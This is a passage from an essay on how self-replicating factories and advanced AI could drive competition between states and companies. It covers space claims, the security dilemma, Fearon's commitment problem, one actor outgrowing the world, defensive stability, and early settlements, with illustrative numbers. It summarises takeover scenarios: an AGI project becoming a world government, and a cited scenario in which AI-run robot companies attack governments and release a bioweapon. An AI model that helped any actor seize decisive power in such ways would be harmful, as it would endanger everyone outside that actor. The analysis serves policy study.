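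Forethought leaves open whether a country could claim a larger share of space than its share of the world economy. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could get only 60 per cent of the new resources, expanding into space would not improve its relative position. To get a larger share, it would need some advantage from going first, and there are at least two possible advantages.

Some places are much better than others, and factories cannot make more of them. Satellites in geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stay over the same spot on the ground, but the ring has limited room. On the Moon, a few ridges near the poles get sunlight almost all the time and lie close to ice. Solar collectors close to the Sun would also shade any that a latecomer placed further out.

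The other is manufacturing away from Earth. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it off the Moon. A country with a self-copying factory on the Moon could build its next machines there while its rivals were still launching theirs from Earth. As on Earth, a head start of three doublings would make the leader eight times as large as its rival. If both kept growing at the same pace until they had claimed everything, the leader would permanently hold 89 per cent of the total.

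That calculation is less alarming than it looks, because the race would be long. An economy that already used all the sunlight falling on the Earth would need 31 more doublings to use the Sun's whole output. A rival that started three years late but grew a tenth faster would almost have caught up by then. The rival would also have decades to bargain, copy the leader's methods or interfere. It could interfere long before the leader was out of reach, since it could attack the launch pads that the leader's rockets use. Davidson expects other countries to resist if they think the leader will become strong enough to dominate them, though the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

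A country that claims an asteroid can keep others off it only if it has machines there or others obey a rule that excludes them. A few machines might be enough to hold a small, valuable place such as a lunar ridge, so the advantage of going first is most believable there and least believable for the bulk of the solar system, which nobody could occupy quickly.

### What space law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids any country to make the Moon or another celestial body its own territory, whether by claiming, using or occupying it. It gives every country the right to explore and use space, and free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A country still owns whatever it launches, so it can own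 a factory on the Moon but not the ground underneath.

The Outer Space Treaty does not specify who owns the metal that a factory mines in space. A 2015 American law lets citizens keep and sell what they extract there. The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords in 2020, a set of principles that also supports extraction and holds that it is not in itself a claim to territory. The Accords also provide for "safety zones", areas around a site where others should give notice and coordinate before they operate. Dozens more countries have signed since, but China and Russia have not, and the Accords are not legally binding. A 1979 agreement that treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind has had little effect, because the United States, China and Russia have not joined it.

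These rules suit small outposts. Nobody may own the Moon, but a factory that doubles every year could cover a large part of it without any country claiming the land. Lawyers could argue that this is taking territory by occupation, which the treaty forbids, or that it is just the free use the treaty protects. A safety zone around every machine might keep others out of a region as effectively as a border. The rules also don't give any country a set share of the sunlight in space. The UN's telecommunication agency does coordinate the use of positions in geostationary orbit, but mostly by who applies first.

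No court or police force could make a great power obey these rules, though a government might comply to keep its rivals bound by them too. It could also leave lawfully, since the Outer Space Treaty lets any member withdraw on one year's notice, and its factories could double in number during that year.

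## Security as a reason to keep competing

A treaty that a great power can leave on a year's notice gives its rivals little protection. This matters even to a government that has all the goods and territory it wants, though according to premise 4 such a government would have no reason to outdo anyone.

### How contented states end up racing

Binder points out that an automated economy would need no human workers to build weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with such an economy could therefore field far more firepower than a populous one without it. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

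A rival's good intentions give no lasting protection, because a peaceful government can fall and its successor inherits the factories. Promises don't help either, since nobody could enforce them. Each side therefore has to consider what the other could do in five years as well as what it wants today. Even if neither wants anything the other owns, the obvious precaution against a fast-growing neighbour is to grow at least as fast.

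Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Whatever one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them end up with more weapons but are no safer. Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* recounts Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that the problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Self-replicating factories make it harder to tell, because even civilian growth is ambiguous. When a country doubles its machine shops, its neighbors can't tell whether it plans to build houses or drones.

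A large gap in output doesn't always cause fear. The Dutch don't arm against Germany, even though its economy is about four times the size of theirs and it occupied their country in the 1940s. The two countries are allies with closely linked economies and similar governments. The security argument applies most clearly to states that already distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

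### The debate over relative gains

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued about how far this fear limits cooperation. Grieco took the pessimistic side in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Without a world government, he argued, a state may turn down a deal that would make it richer because its partner would gain even more. The value of a deal to such a state is

*U* = *V* − *s*(*W* − *V*)

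where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *s* measures how much it worries about the gap. Suppose a deal to share robot designs would bring country A three units of output and country B five. A refuses if *s* is above 1.5. If self-replicating factories multiply both gains by a thousand, A still refuses at the same values of *s*, so plenty does nothing to make this kind of state more cooperative.

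Snidal replied that the worry fades when there are many states. In a world of ten states, the same deal leaves A two units further behind B but puts it three units further ahead of each of the other eight. This reply would be much weaker if only two blocs owned self-replicating factories, because gaining on anyone else would do little for either bloc's security.

In Powell's model, states care only about their own wealth, not about the gap between them, but they can use force to get more. If states lose little by fighting, one that gains more from a deal can use its new strength against its partner, which would have done better to refuse. The gap is harmless when fighting is ruinous, and both can safely get richer. E-IR, an international relations website, concludes hopefully that globalisation is moving the world towards the second case.

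Automation could weaken trade as a restraint on war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI might lead to the deaths of nearly everyone. In one scenario, robots and cheap solar power make countries so self-sufficient that they come to see their relations with each other as expendable. Diplomacy through trade then becomes less effective, and each country's preparations for war alarm the others. Leaders program their border drones with rules meant to look tough, and when one side crosses a line, the machines on both sides escalate faster than anyone can stop them.

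The debate ended without agreement. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model leaves out other reasons to worry about a partner's gains. Snidal offered a further proof of his result, and Powell defended trying out different assumptions. Powell's version is the most useful for testing premise 4 because its answer depends on what a war would cost rather than on how jealous states are of one another.

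### Striking before the rival grows

War is destructive, so there is nearly always some division of what is at stake that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why sensible governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and has a motive to misrepresent them. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

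Suppose A and B are equally strong and share an income of 1 a year. B knows that A's factories are about to pull two years ahead, which will give A four times B's output. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of total output, that the winner takes everything, and that a war would permanently destroy a tenth of the income.

If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 0.9 a year, which is worth 0.45 on average. If B waits, A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. A could then expect 0.72 a year from a war, so it will demand at least that much, leaving B with at most 0.28. Even if A offered B the whole of the first year's income not to attack, B would do better by attacking unless it valued next year's income at less than about 76 per cent of this year's.

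Both would be better off if B kept half for ever. A would promise this today, but once it is four times as strong it will have reason to ask for more, and B knows it. So B attacks, although neither side has lied, misjudged the other or wanted a war. In Fearon's account, a declining state like B can attack without expecting to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

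Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple rule for such cases. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything, a patient declining state fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the example, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.1. B would keep the peace if a war destroyed more than about 23 per cent of the income.

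The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because A can make new concessions as the balance moves. If two equal countries grow at 3 and 1 per cent a year, the faster one's share rises by about half a percentage point in a year, so a war that would destroy even 1 per cent of everything isn't worth starting. If one country instead doubles its output in a year while the other stands still, its share rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and the other is deterred from attacking only if war would destroy more than about 14 per cent of everything. Monteiro and Debs note that large, rapid shifts in economic power have been exceedingly rare. Self-replicating factories could make them common, so the long record of rising powers that their rivals did not attack is weaker evidence of future peace than it seems.

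Past wars suggest that governments think this way. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon doubts that Germany's fear caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear did make German leaders more willing to risk war.

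A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. On Powell's figures, if a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the temptation to attack becomes too strong for peace to hold once the side that strikes first wins about 56 per cent of the time. If factories run on software, disabling the other side's machines first might give such an advantage. But Fearon found no sign that leaders reasoned like gunslingers even in July 1914, when many of them believed that striking first was an advantage. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

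Abundance helps with part of this. The worked example assumes that B cares only about the average payoff of its gamble, but a state with modest wants has less reason to risk everything when even its smaller share is vast, as in Drexler's thousandfold case. If A would only ask for a larger share of the goods, a contented B could agree.

But A might want more than goods. If A became certain to win a war, B could keep only as much as A would lose by fighting. A might then demand control of B's army, its laws or its choice of leaders, and cheap houses would not compensate B's government for being removed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, similarly argues that other countries would much prefer a share in the leader's abundance to a nuclear war, if they could believe the offer. But it puts the chance that a country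 which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than half, and after that nobody could punish the country for breaking its word. It also predicts that rivals will misjudge each other, because satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what software it runs.

Fearon mentions that a rising state can give away some of its new strength, or let its rivals make matching gains, so that they have less reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this with territory. The owner of self-replicating factories could do it more easily by handing over a few working sets, since its remaining factories could build replacements. Its rivals would then have less reason to attack because it would have given up its lead.

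### Outgrowing everyone else

The leads described so far came from starting earlier. In the Forethought essay that considers a grab for resources in space, Davidson argues that a lead in size could also widen by itself. Today two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Once machines do all the work, an economy can turn output into more labour, including the labour of inventing things, and this raises output further. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

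*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows this path grows at a rate of *k* times its current output, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose one bloc starts with an output of 60 and another with 40, that they neither trade nor copy each other's inventions, and that *k* is 0.001 per year. Their outputs initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

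| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger bloc has outgrown the smaller one without using force or breaking any rule. The smaller bloc is also two and a half times richer after 15 years than when it started. Drexler's reasoning about plenty implies that it should be content, but the security argument implies that it should be terrified.

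The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output before the end of year 17, so the equation must stop holding before then. Davidson's result also requires the larger bloc to improve its technology faster and to keep the improvements to itself. Binder holds technology fixed, so economies of any size double in the same time, and blocs that start with 60 and 40 per cent of the total would keep those shares.

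The first difficulty is that if countries trade freely, the whole trading group grows faster, and a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States today, can't outgrow a bloc of everyone else. It would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

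No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips pass through many specialised steps in different countries, and a United States that cut itself off would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about making chip machinery. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. The United States would keep its share, and if output was doubling every few weeks, it would soon recover. But the damage could be greater than this suggests, because in Davidson's own equation, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. The two blocs in the table would then take 45 years instead of 15 to reach the same shares, unless they quickly regained the lost output. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and the threat of a break might be enough to win favourable terms of trade.

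The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals could copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier have often grown faster than the leader because they could adopt what it had already invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart, or learn which approach to try from a published chart of a new AI system's performance. The leader's own companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. A German firm might use an American AI to learn how to turn its plant over to self-copying robots. Those robots and their successors would then be in Germany, which could tax them.

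Whether copying is fast enough depends on how good the copier's AI is. If the leader's machines invent things a hundred times faster than people can, a captured robot will be obsolete by the time a human engineer has spent a year learning how it works. But if the copier's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up along with invention, and it should be easier than invention because the copier starts with a working example. So the gap in AI matters more than how well the leader guards its factories.

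A government could try to stop the spread by banning exports, at a heavy cost to its own companies. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this just to dominate other democracies. It might if a small group seized power, or if a group of allies wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. Existing controls on chip exports are a step toward leaving those countries behind.

The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the world's output and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks the objection fails for a single country, because its government can prevent half its economy from breaking away. He thinks it also fails for a bloc that shares an ideology.

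Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack to prevent this. That omission matters because a bloc like the smaller one in the table has the motive that Fearon describes. Its share of world output falls by only half a percentage point in the first year, but by more than seven points in the sixteenth. By the time its share is falling fast, it has a seventh of world output and little hope of winning, so a government that meant to fight would have to do so while the danger still looked slight.

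### Companies as rivals to states

Davidson also considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's useful thinking, but would still need machines to act on it. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy.

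It would have to grow its own before competitors caught up. If the company bought $1 trillion of capital and that capital doubled every month for nine months, it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else's put together. The result depends entirely on the monthly doubling. At Davidson's own estimate of one doubling a year, nine months would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion, and passing $400 trillion would take almost nine years even if nobody else's capital grew. In a later note he called the scenario more plausible than he had first thought, because the company's AI might by then be well beyond human level and able to design much faster factories.

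A company would leak less technology than a country, because it can decide as a single body what to sell and to whom. But it has to operate on some government's territory. Davidson expects that government to have very strong reasons to step in, because industrial power on this scale could become military power. The company would have to hold the government off for months with lobbying, lawsuits and warnings about the economic damage of a shutdown.

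Critch and Tsimerman describe how such a standoff could turn violent. In their scenario, private robot fleets can mine and manufacture enough by 2029 to build more robots without outside help. Governments feel threatened, but parties split over whether to support the new companies or the old defence industry, and legislatures pass nothing. Employees who believe their company can protect them become more loyal to it than to their country, and those who disagree leave. Then one company shoots down foreign spy drones and launches an unauthorised attack on the country that sent them. Its own government sends in the police, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and the army moves against it. Robotics companies elsewhere become afraid and fight their own governments, until one of them releases a biological weapon.

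This story is meant to show that such an outcome is possible, and several steps could easily go differently. A legislature might act in time, or the company's staff might refuse an illegal order. The early steps are the most believable, because governments control companies partly through what companies need from them, such as customers, permits, electricity and a legal workforce. A firm that supplied its own power, labour and machines would need little from a government except land.

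The commitment problem can also arise within a state. Powell notes that the same logic explains some coups and civil wars, in which one faction uses force because it doesn't trust a rival to share power once the rival has grown stronger. Even if a company sincerely promised to obey the law for ever, a government that expected the company's factories to outnumber its own would have reason to nationalise them while it still could. The company, foreseeing that, would have reason to arm. Courts and shared citizenship make such a conflict much less likely than one between two states, but only as long as the courts can enforce their rulings against the company.

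### Whether defence could make growth harmless

Drexler's argument that plenty favours cooperation has to address security, because a state that fears for its survival will not be satisfied with a fair share of the goods. Drexler claims that defence can be stable even when resources are unequal, so that one actor's wealth "need not threaten the security of another". If he is right, a country could be no less safe after its neighbour became ten times richer, and premise 4 survives this objection.

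Drexler makes his fullest case in *Coercive Cooperation*, where he assigns illustrative scores to the choices facing two great powers. If both aim for stable defence, each gets 95. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try to dominate, each faces a gamble between those extremes. Drexler thinks that well-informed states with confidence in each other would choose defence, and that states don't do so today because they consider stable defence technically impossible.

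The scores don't quite support this, because trying to dominate scores higher whatever the other side does. It gets 100 instead of 95 against a rival that cooperates, and an average of about zero instead of -100 against one that doesn't. Drexler also concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

Good defences would change the choice, however. Suppose an attempt to dominate a well-defended rival sometimes fails, and that failure leads to an arms race worth zero on average. The attempt is then worth less than 95 if it fails more than one time in twenty, so even defences that were far from perfect could remove the temptation. But a state whose rival was already trying to dominate would still do better to join the race than to rely on defences that might fail. The situation would therefore be stable if both sides defended or if both raced.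 Fearon thinks that a small number of states should be able to negotiate the better outcome if coordination is the only obstacle. They would also have to be sure that the other side had given up the race.

Drexler wants to achieve this with huge numbers of weapons that can only defend, along with inspections that reveal agreed facts about each side's forces while keeping other information secret. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he adds verified software and supply chains, so that a defensive system can't conceal a way to turn it into something else. If both sides can verify that they are building few offensive weapons, they can build as many defensive ones as it takes, so defence doesn't have to be cheaper than attack, weapon for weapon. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, an online discussion of his ideas, also emphasises that better verification could distinguish a defensive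 build-up from an offensive one, which has been hard to do in the past.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the inspectors would have to do. Suppose A produces 90 units a year and B produces 10, and stopping a missile takes five times as much output as building one. If A made only missiles, B would need 450 units a year to stop them, 45 times its whole output. If a treaty limited A to one unit of missiles, B could protect itself with five units of defences. But even a full year of B's output could stop only two units of missiles, which A could build in about eight days by converting all its factories. B's safety would depend on noticing the conversion within days, or on limits on the factories themselves.

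Nuclear arms control never had to work that fast, and it still required many supporting measures. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists alliances, early-warning systems, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, several American-Soviet treaties with their own means of verification, and export controls on missile technology. Inspectors could count missile silos, but general-purpose factories and the software that runs them are much harder to classify. AI might also make inspectors far more capable, however.

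Drexler's defences would have to stay cheap as a share of the economy, as well as being effective. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state fights because deterring its rival year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose two equal powers each spend a fifth of their output on arms, so each keeps 0.4 of the total. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything and the winner could then disarm, an even chance of winning is worth 0.45, which is more than either side keeps in peace. Making both sides a thousand times richer doesn't change this comparison if arms still absorb a fifth of output.

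Nobody has shown that such a system would work. Drexler gives no design, cost estimate or test, and says the subject needs more investigation. He relies on what he calls a truism, that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to prevent an engineered pandemic, and he admits that intervention on this scale raises the prospect of a dystopia. The truism also applies equally to an attacker whose AI is as well placed as the defender's. A brief from CWPS (2025), which argues that cheap autonomous drones now favour attackers, proposes a regularly updated index comparing the cost and performance of offence and defence, which would at least give the two sides some evidence to discuss.

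Even a sound design could fail before it was in place. Drexler warns that if one power became confident of winning the race for decisive AI, a rival might see this as a threat to its existence and strike first. He therefore wants governments to prepare plans now and switch to them late in the race but before a crisis. They would have to recognise the right moment while still competing.

Nuclear weapons are the best existing support for his general claim. They protect by threatening retaliation rather than by blocking an attack. North Korea has roughly a thousandth of America's output, but its warheads make it very dangerous to invade. A poorer side can therefore be as safe as a richer one, as long as it can do unacceptable damage. It would lose that protection if the richer side's machines became able to find and destroy its warheads before it could launch them.

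## The case that competition would be brief

A state that is about to lose its last protection has little time left to bargain, and its rivalry with the richer side may soon be over. Someone who expects a fierce contest over self-replicating factories can therefore still expect a short one. It could end in four ways:

- Satiation: every powerful actor has all it wants and stops trying to get more.
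- Victory: one actor gains a decisive advantage, and the others can no longer compete.
- Settlement: the rivals agree on how to share future resources and can enforce the agreement.
- Exhaustion: the actors have claimed everything within reach, and growth stops.

Abundance would end competition only through satiation. A victory would end it by defeating the other actors, a settlement by binding rivals to a treaty, and exhaustion by leaving nothing unclaimed to race for. In those three cases, the actors may want more just as much as before.

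### Years and doublings

The table gives rough durations. Those for satiation and exhaustion start at full automation and assume that output doubles in four years, then in two, then every year. Those for victory and settlement start when output is already doubling every year.

| Ending | Assumption | Years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Actors want nothing more once output is 20 to 100 times today's | 8 to 11 | 4 to 7 |
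| Victory | The leader doubles every six months, and a 10- to 1,000-fold lead is decisive | 3 to 10 | 7 to 20 (leader) |
| Settlement | Talks take as long as some past agreements did | 2.5 to 9 | 2.5 to 9 |
| Exhaustion | Growth stops when machines use all the sunlight reaching Earth, or all the Sun's output | 17 to 48 | 13 to 44 |

If factories doubled their output every year, even a ten-year contest would include as much growth as about 230 years at the ordinary rate of 3 per cent a year. Small differences between rivals could therefore become large. Suppose two rivals start equal, and one doubles its output every 12 months and the other every 13. After ten years, the faster one has 63 per cent of their combined output. With the same proportional difference at ordinary growth rates, it would have 50.6 per cent after ten years.

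Satiation would end competition only if every powerful actor had satiable goals, cared little about rank and felt safe at the same time. If each of five actors had an independent 80 per cent chance of being content, the chance that all five were content would be only 33 per cent. One ambitious actor could keep the others competing out of fear.

Victory could come sooner if the first project to build AGI turned into a world government, a possibility described in Forethought's work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026). If AGI soon led to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers.

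Rivals might be able to stop it. A government can monitor a private company and take it over. If a government runs the project, other countries can threaten it with war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shares its AI. They would have less leverage over a group of allies that owned the whole chip supply chain.

Even a huge lead may not bring victory if a rival has nuclear weapons, and the leader may choose not to use its advantage. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, summarises a November 2026 podcast about how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. The researcher Avi Parrack expects the country to build the means to break nuclear deterrence from space but not to use them. Its rivals would then still be competing, and the podcast also covers how they might fight back with jamming, hacking, lasers and strikes on launch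 sites.

Rivalry could continue inside the winning side too. If several countries ran the project together and each citizen had a vote, the country that multiplied its digital citizens fastest could take control. Forethought therefore suggests fixing each country's votes in advance.

Resources would run out quickly only if the actors stayed in the solar system. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out that almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie beyond it. Ships can't travel faster than light, so growth beyond the solar system could not keep doubling every year. If ships spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so after a thousand years the next doubling takes another 260 years. A race for the galaxy's stars could last tens of thousands of years. Even after everything had been claimed, owners could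 still attack each other, and once growth had stopped, an attacker would no longer risk missing future growth.

### A bargain between rivals who don't know who will win

A settlement is the only one of these endings that rivals could agree on before they know how the contest will turn out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that they should consider settling early, and compares the deal to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes the house. Its main example assumes that either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage and that neither knows which.

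Suppose the winner would get 99 per cent of everything and the loser 1 per cent, and each side has an even chance. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed share *s*, where

ln *s* = ½ ln 99 + ½ ln 1

so *s* is the square root of 99, or about 10 per cent. Each side should prefer any guaranteed share above that, and an even split offers five times as much. With linear utility, the gamble is worth its average, 50 per cent, and an even split gains neither side anything.

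A state with logarithmic utility values the gamble at 10 per cent of the total, whether output grows a thousandfold or not at all. This argument for cooperation therefore doesn't require the enormous growth that Drexler's does, only that all sides are unsure who will win.

The argument also depends on defeat being severe. In Forethought's example, each side has ten units today, and the winner would get 10,000 while the loser fell back to one. The gamble is then worth only 100 units to each side, against 5,000 from an even split. But if both sides expected the winner to leave the loser a fifth of everything, the gamble would be worth 40 per cent of the total to each, against 50 per cent from an even split, and they would have much less reason to go to the trouble of a treaty.

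A deal can work even if only one side dislikes risk. If side A has logarithmic utility and side B has linear utility, A will accept anything above 10 per cent of the resources and B anything above 50, which leaves 40 percentage points to bargain over. Two sides with linear utility would gain only what they saved by avoiding the contest. If the contest would destroy a tenth of the resources, they would have 10 percentage points to share.

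The essay describes a second kind of deal for rivals who are unsure whether the boom will happen at all. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if it happens and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the boom comes, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises the value of Annie's prospects from the equivalent of 55 guaranteed units to 66, and of Bob's from about 32 to about 35. Similarly, a cautious country could sell part of its gains from a possible boom to an ambitious one in return for protection against stagnation.

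### Why the chance passes

As the two sides learn who is likely to win, they have less to gain from a deal. The next table changes only the odds, keeping the 99-to-1 outcome and logarithmic utility.

| A's chance of winning | Least share A accepts | Least share B accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 39% | 2.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 63% | 1.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 1.0% | 4% |

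A rejects an even split once its chance of winning passes about 85 per cent. In Forethought's example, where the loser does worse, that threshold is about 92 per cent. A deal remains possible even when A's chance of winning is 99 per cent, but B would get barely more than it could expect after defeat.

Forethought shows that if the weaker side waits in the hope of better odds, the total gain to bargain over falls on average, whatever the odds are now. Suppose A's chance is 80 per cent, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90. The two sides would then have 71 or 36 points to bargain over, an average of about 54, compared with 58 today. If they always divided the gain in the same proportions, the stronger side could still do better by waiting. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share of today's gain and still do better than if they had waited.

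This reasoning assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each will demand 63 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. This is a real danger because governments have a motive to misrepresent their strength. Two overconfident rivals could fail to reach a deal even though an outsider would put their odds at fifty-fifty.

If the two rivals value resources linearly, avoiding the contest saves them a tenth of everything to share whatever their odds of winning, so they lose nothing by waiting to make a deal until just before the contest would start. Early deals matter most to actors who care more about avoiding ruin than about gaining everything.

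### Making a division hold

An agreement signed when the odds are even has to hold after both sides learn who would have won. Once one side is sure it could take 99 per cent, the commitment problem is as serious as before, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would hardly deter that side from breaking the agreement. Forethought considers several remedies and is "fairly unsure" that they would work, though more hopeful than not.

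The most familiar kind of settlement is matched growth, in which both sides expand in step, watch each other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The American-Soviet nuclear arms treaties worked roughly this way. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Drexler's plan is the opposite, since it would make both sides safe through stronger defences. A settlement would have to choose between the two approaches or combine them very carefully.

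AI might also let governments make binding commitments. A state could give control of retaliation to a system that would act even if the state's leaders no longer wanted to, or install one that would damage the state's own economy if the state broke an agreement. The other side would have to inspect the software and be sure it was the real version. A third possibility is a joint military force, run by AI that both sides helped design and strong enough to punish either. Past governments could not build such a force safely, because whoever took control of it would have ruled everyone. Forethought thinks a tamper-proof AI might solve this. Nobody has built one, and both powers' survival would depend on the first one working.

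Smaller deals would require less trust. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global communications satellite network, began under temporary agreements. Talks on permanent ones started after five years and took another four. But an expiry date would give each of two fast-growing rivals a reason to race for the stronger position before the next round of talks, and in 30 years they could double in size 30 times.

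A secret lead could undermine any of these schemes. Suppose both visible economies double every year, and one government also runs a hidden programme that starts at a hundredth of the size of its visible economy and doubles every six months. The hidden programme would match the visible economy in less than seven years. Mines and power stations on that scale would be hard to conceal from satellites. Better AI is easier to hide, and it could design the faster factories before anyone built them.

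Domestic politics makes a settlement even harder. A president would have to tell voters that the country was giving up half of what it might have won outright. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a later president may want to leave it. The world economy could double four times in a four-year term, so it might be sixteen times larger when a new government takes office than when its predecessor signed the treaty. Officials could also misjudge what they were giving away. Forethought notes that when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums.

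One safeguard would be a clause that cancels the deal if a later AI system judges that the parties made it unwisely. Between great powers, such a clause might also give the side that had pulled ahead an excuse to leave. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a summary of the essay, suggested agreeing only on general principles and letting wiser people settle the terms later. But by then everyone may know who is stronger, and the purpose of an early deal is to agree before anyone knows.

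Other readers wanted to avoid a division into two camps. One proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence that gave weight to both countries' values, which would remove the need for a separate enforcer. Another preferred that the two countries agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Such a pause could also keep the odds uncertain for longer, leaving more time for a settlement, but the two governments would have to enforce the pause first.

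Forethought's basic case for such deals is that everyone who signs gains and nobody else is hurt. The second claim is doubtful when two governments divide most of the future between them, since nearly four-fifths of humanity lives in other countries. In its note on world government, Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the leading AI, cut corners on safety or attack, and says that they need large benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty is safe. The two powers could provide the benefits. If each gave up 10 percentage points of an even split, the rest of the world would have 20 per cent, and each power would keep 40 per cent, still four times what its gamble was worth. The promises would be harder to believe, because the excluded countries could not enforce them.

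### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed limits on AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, their officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

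Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced agreements to continue the AI dialogue, with another round by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American one on both points. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

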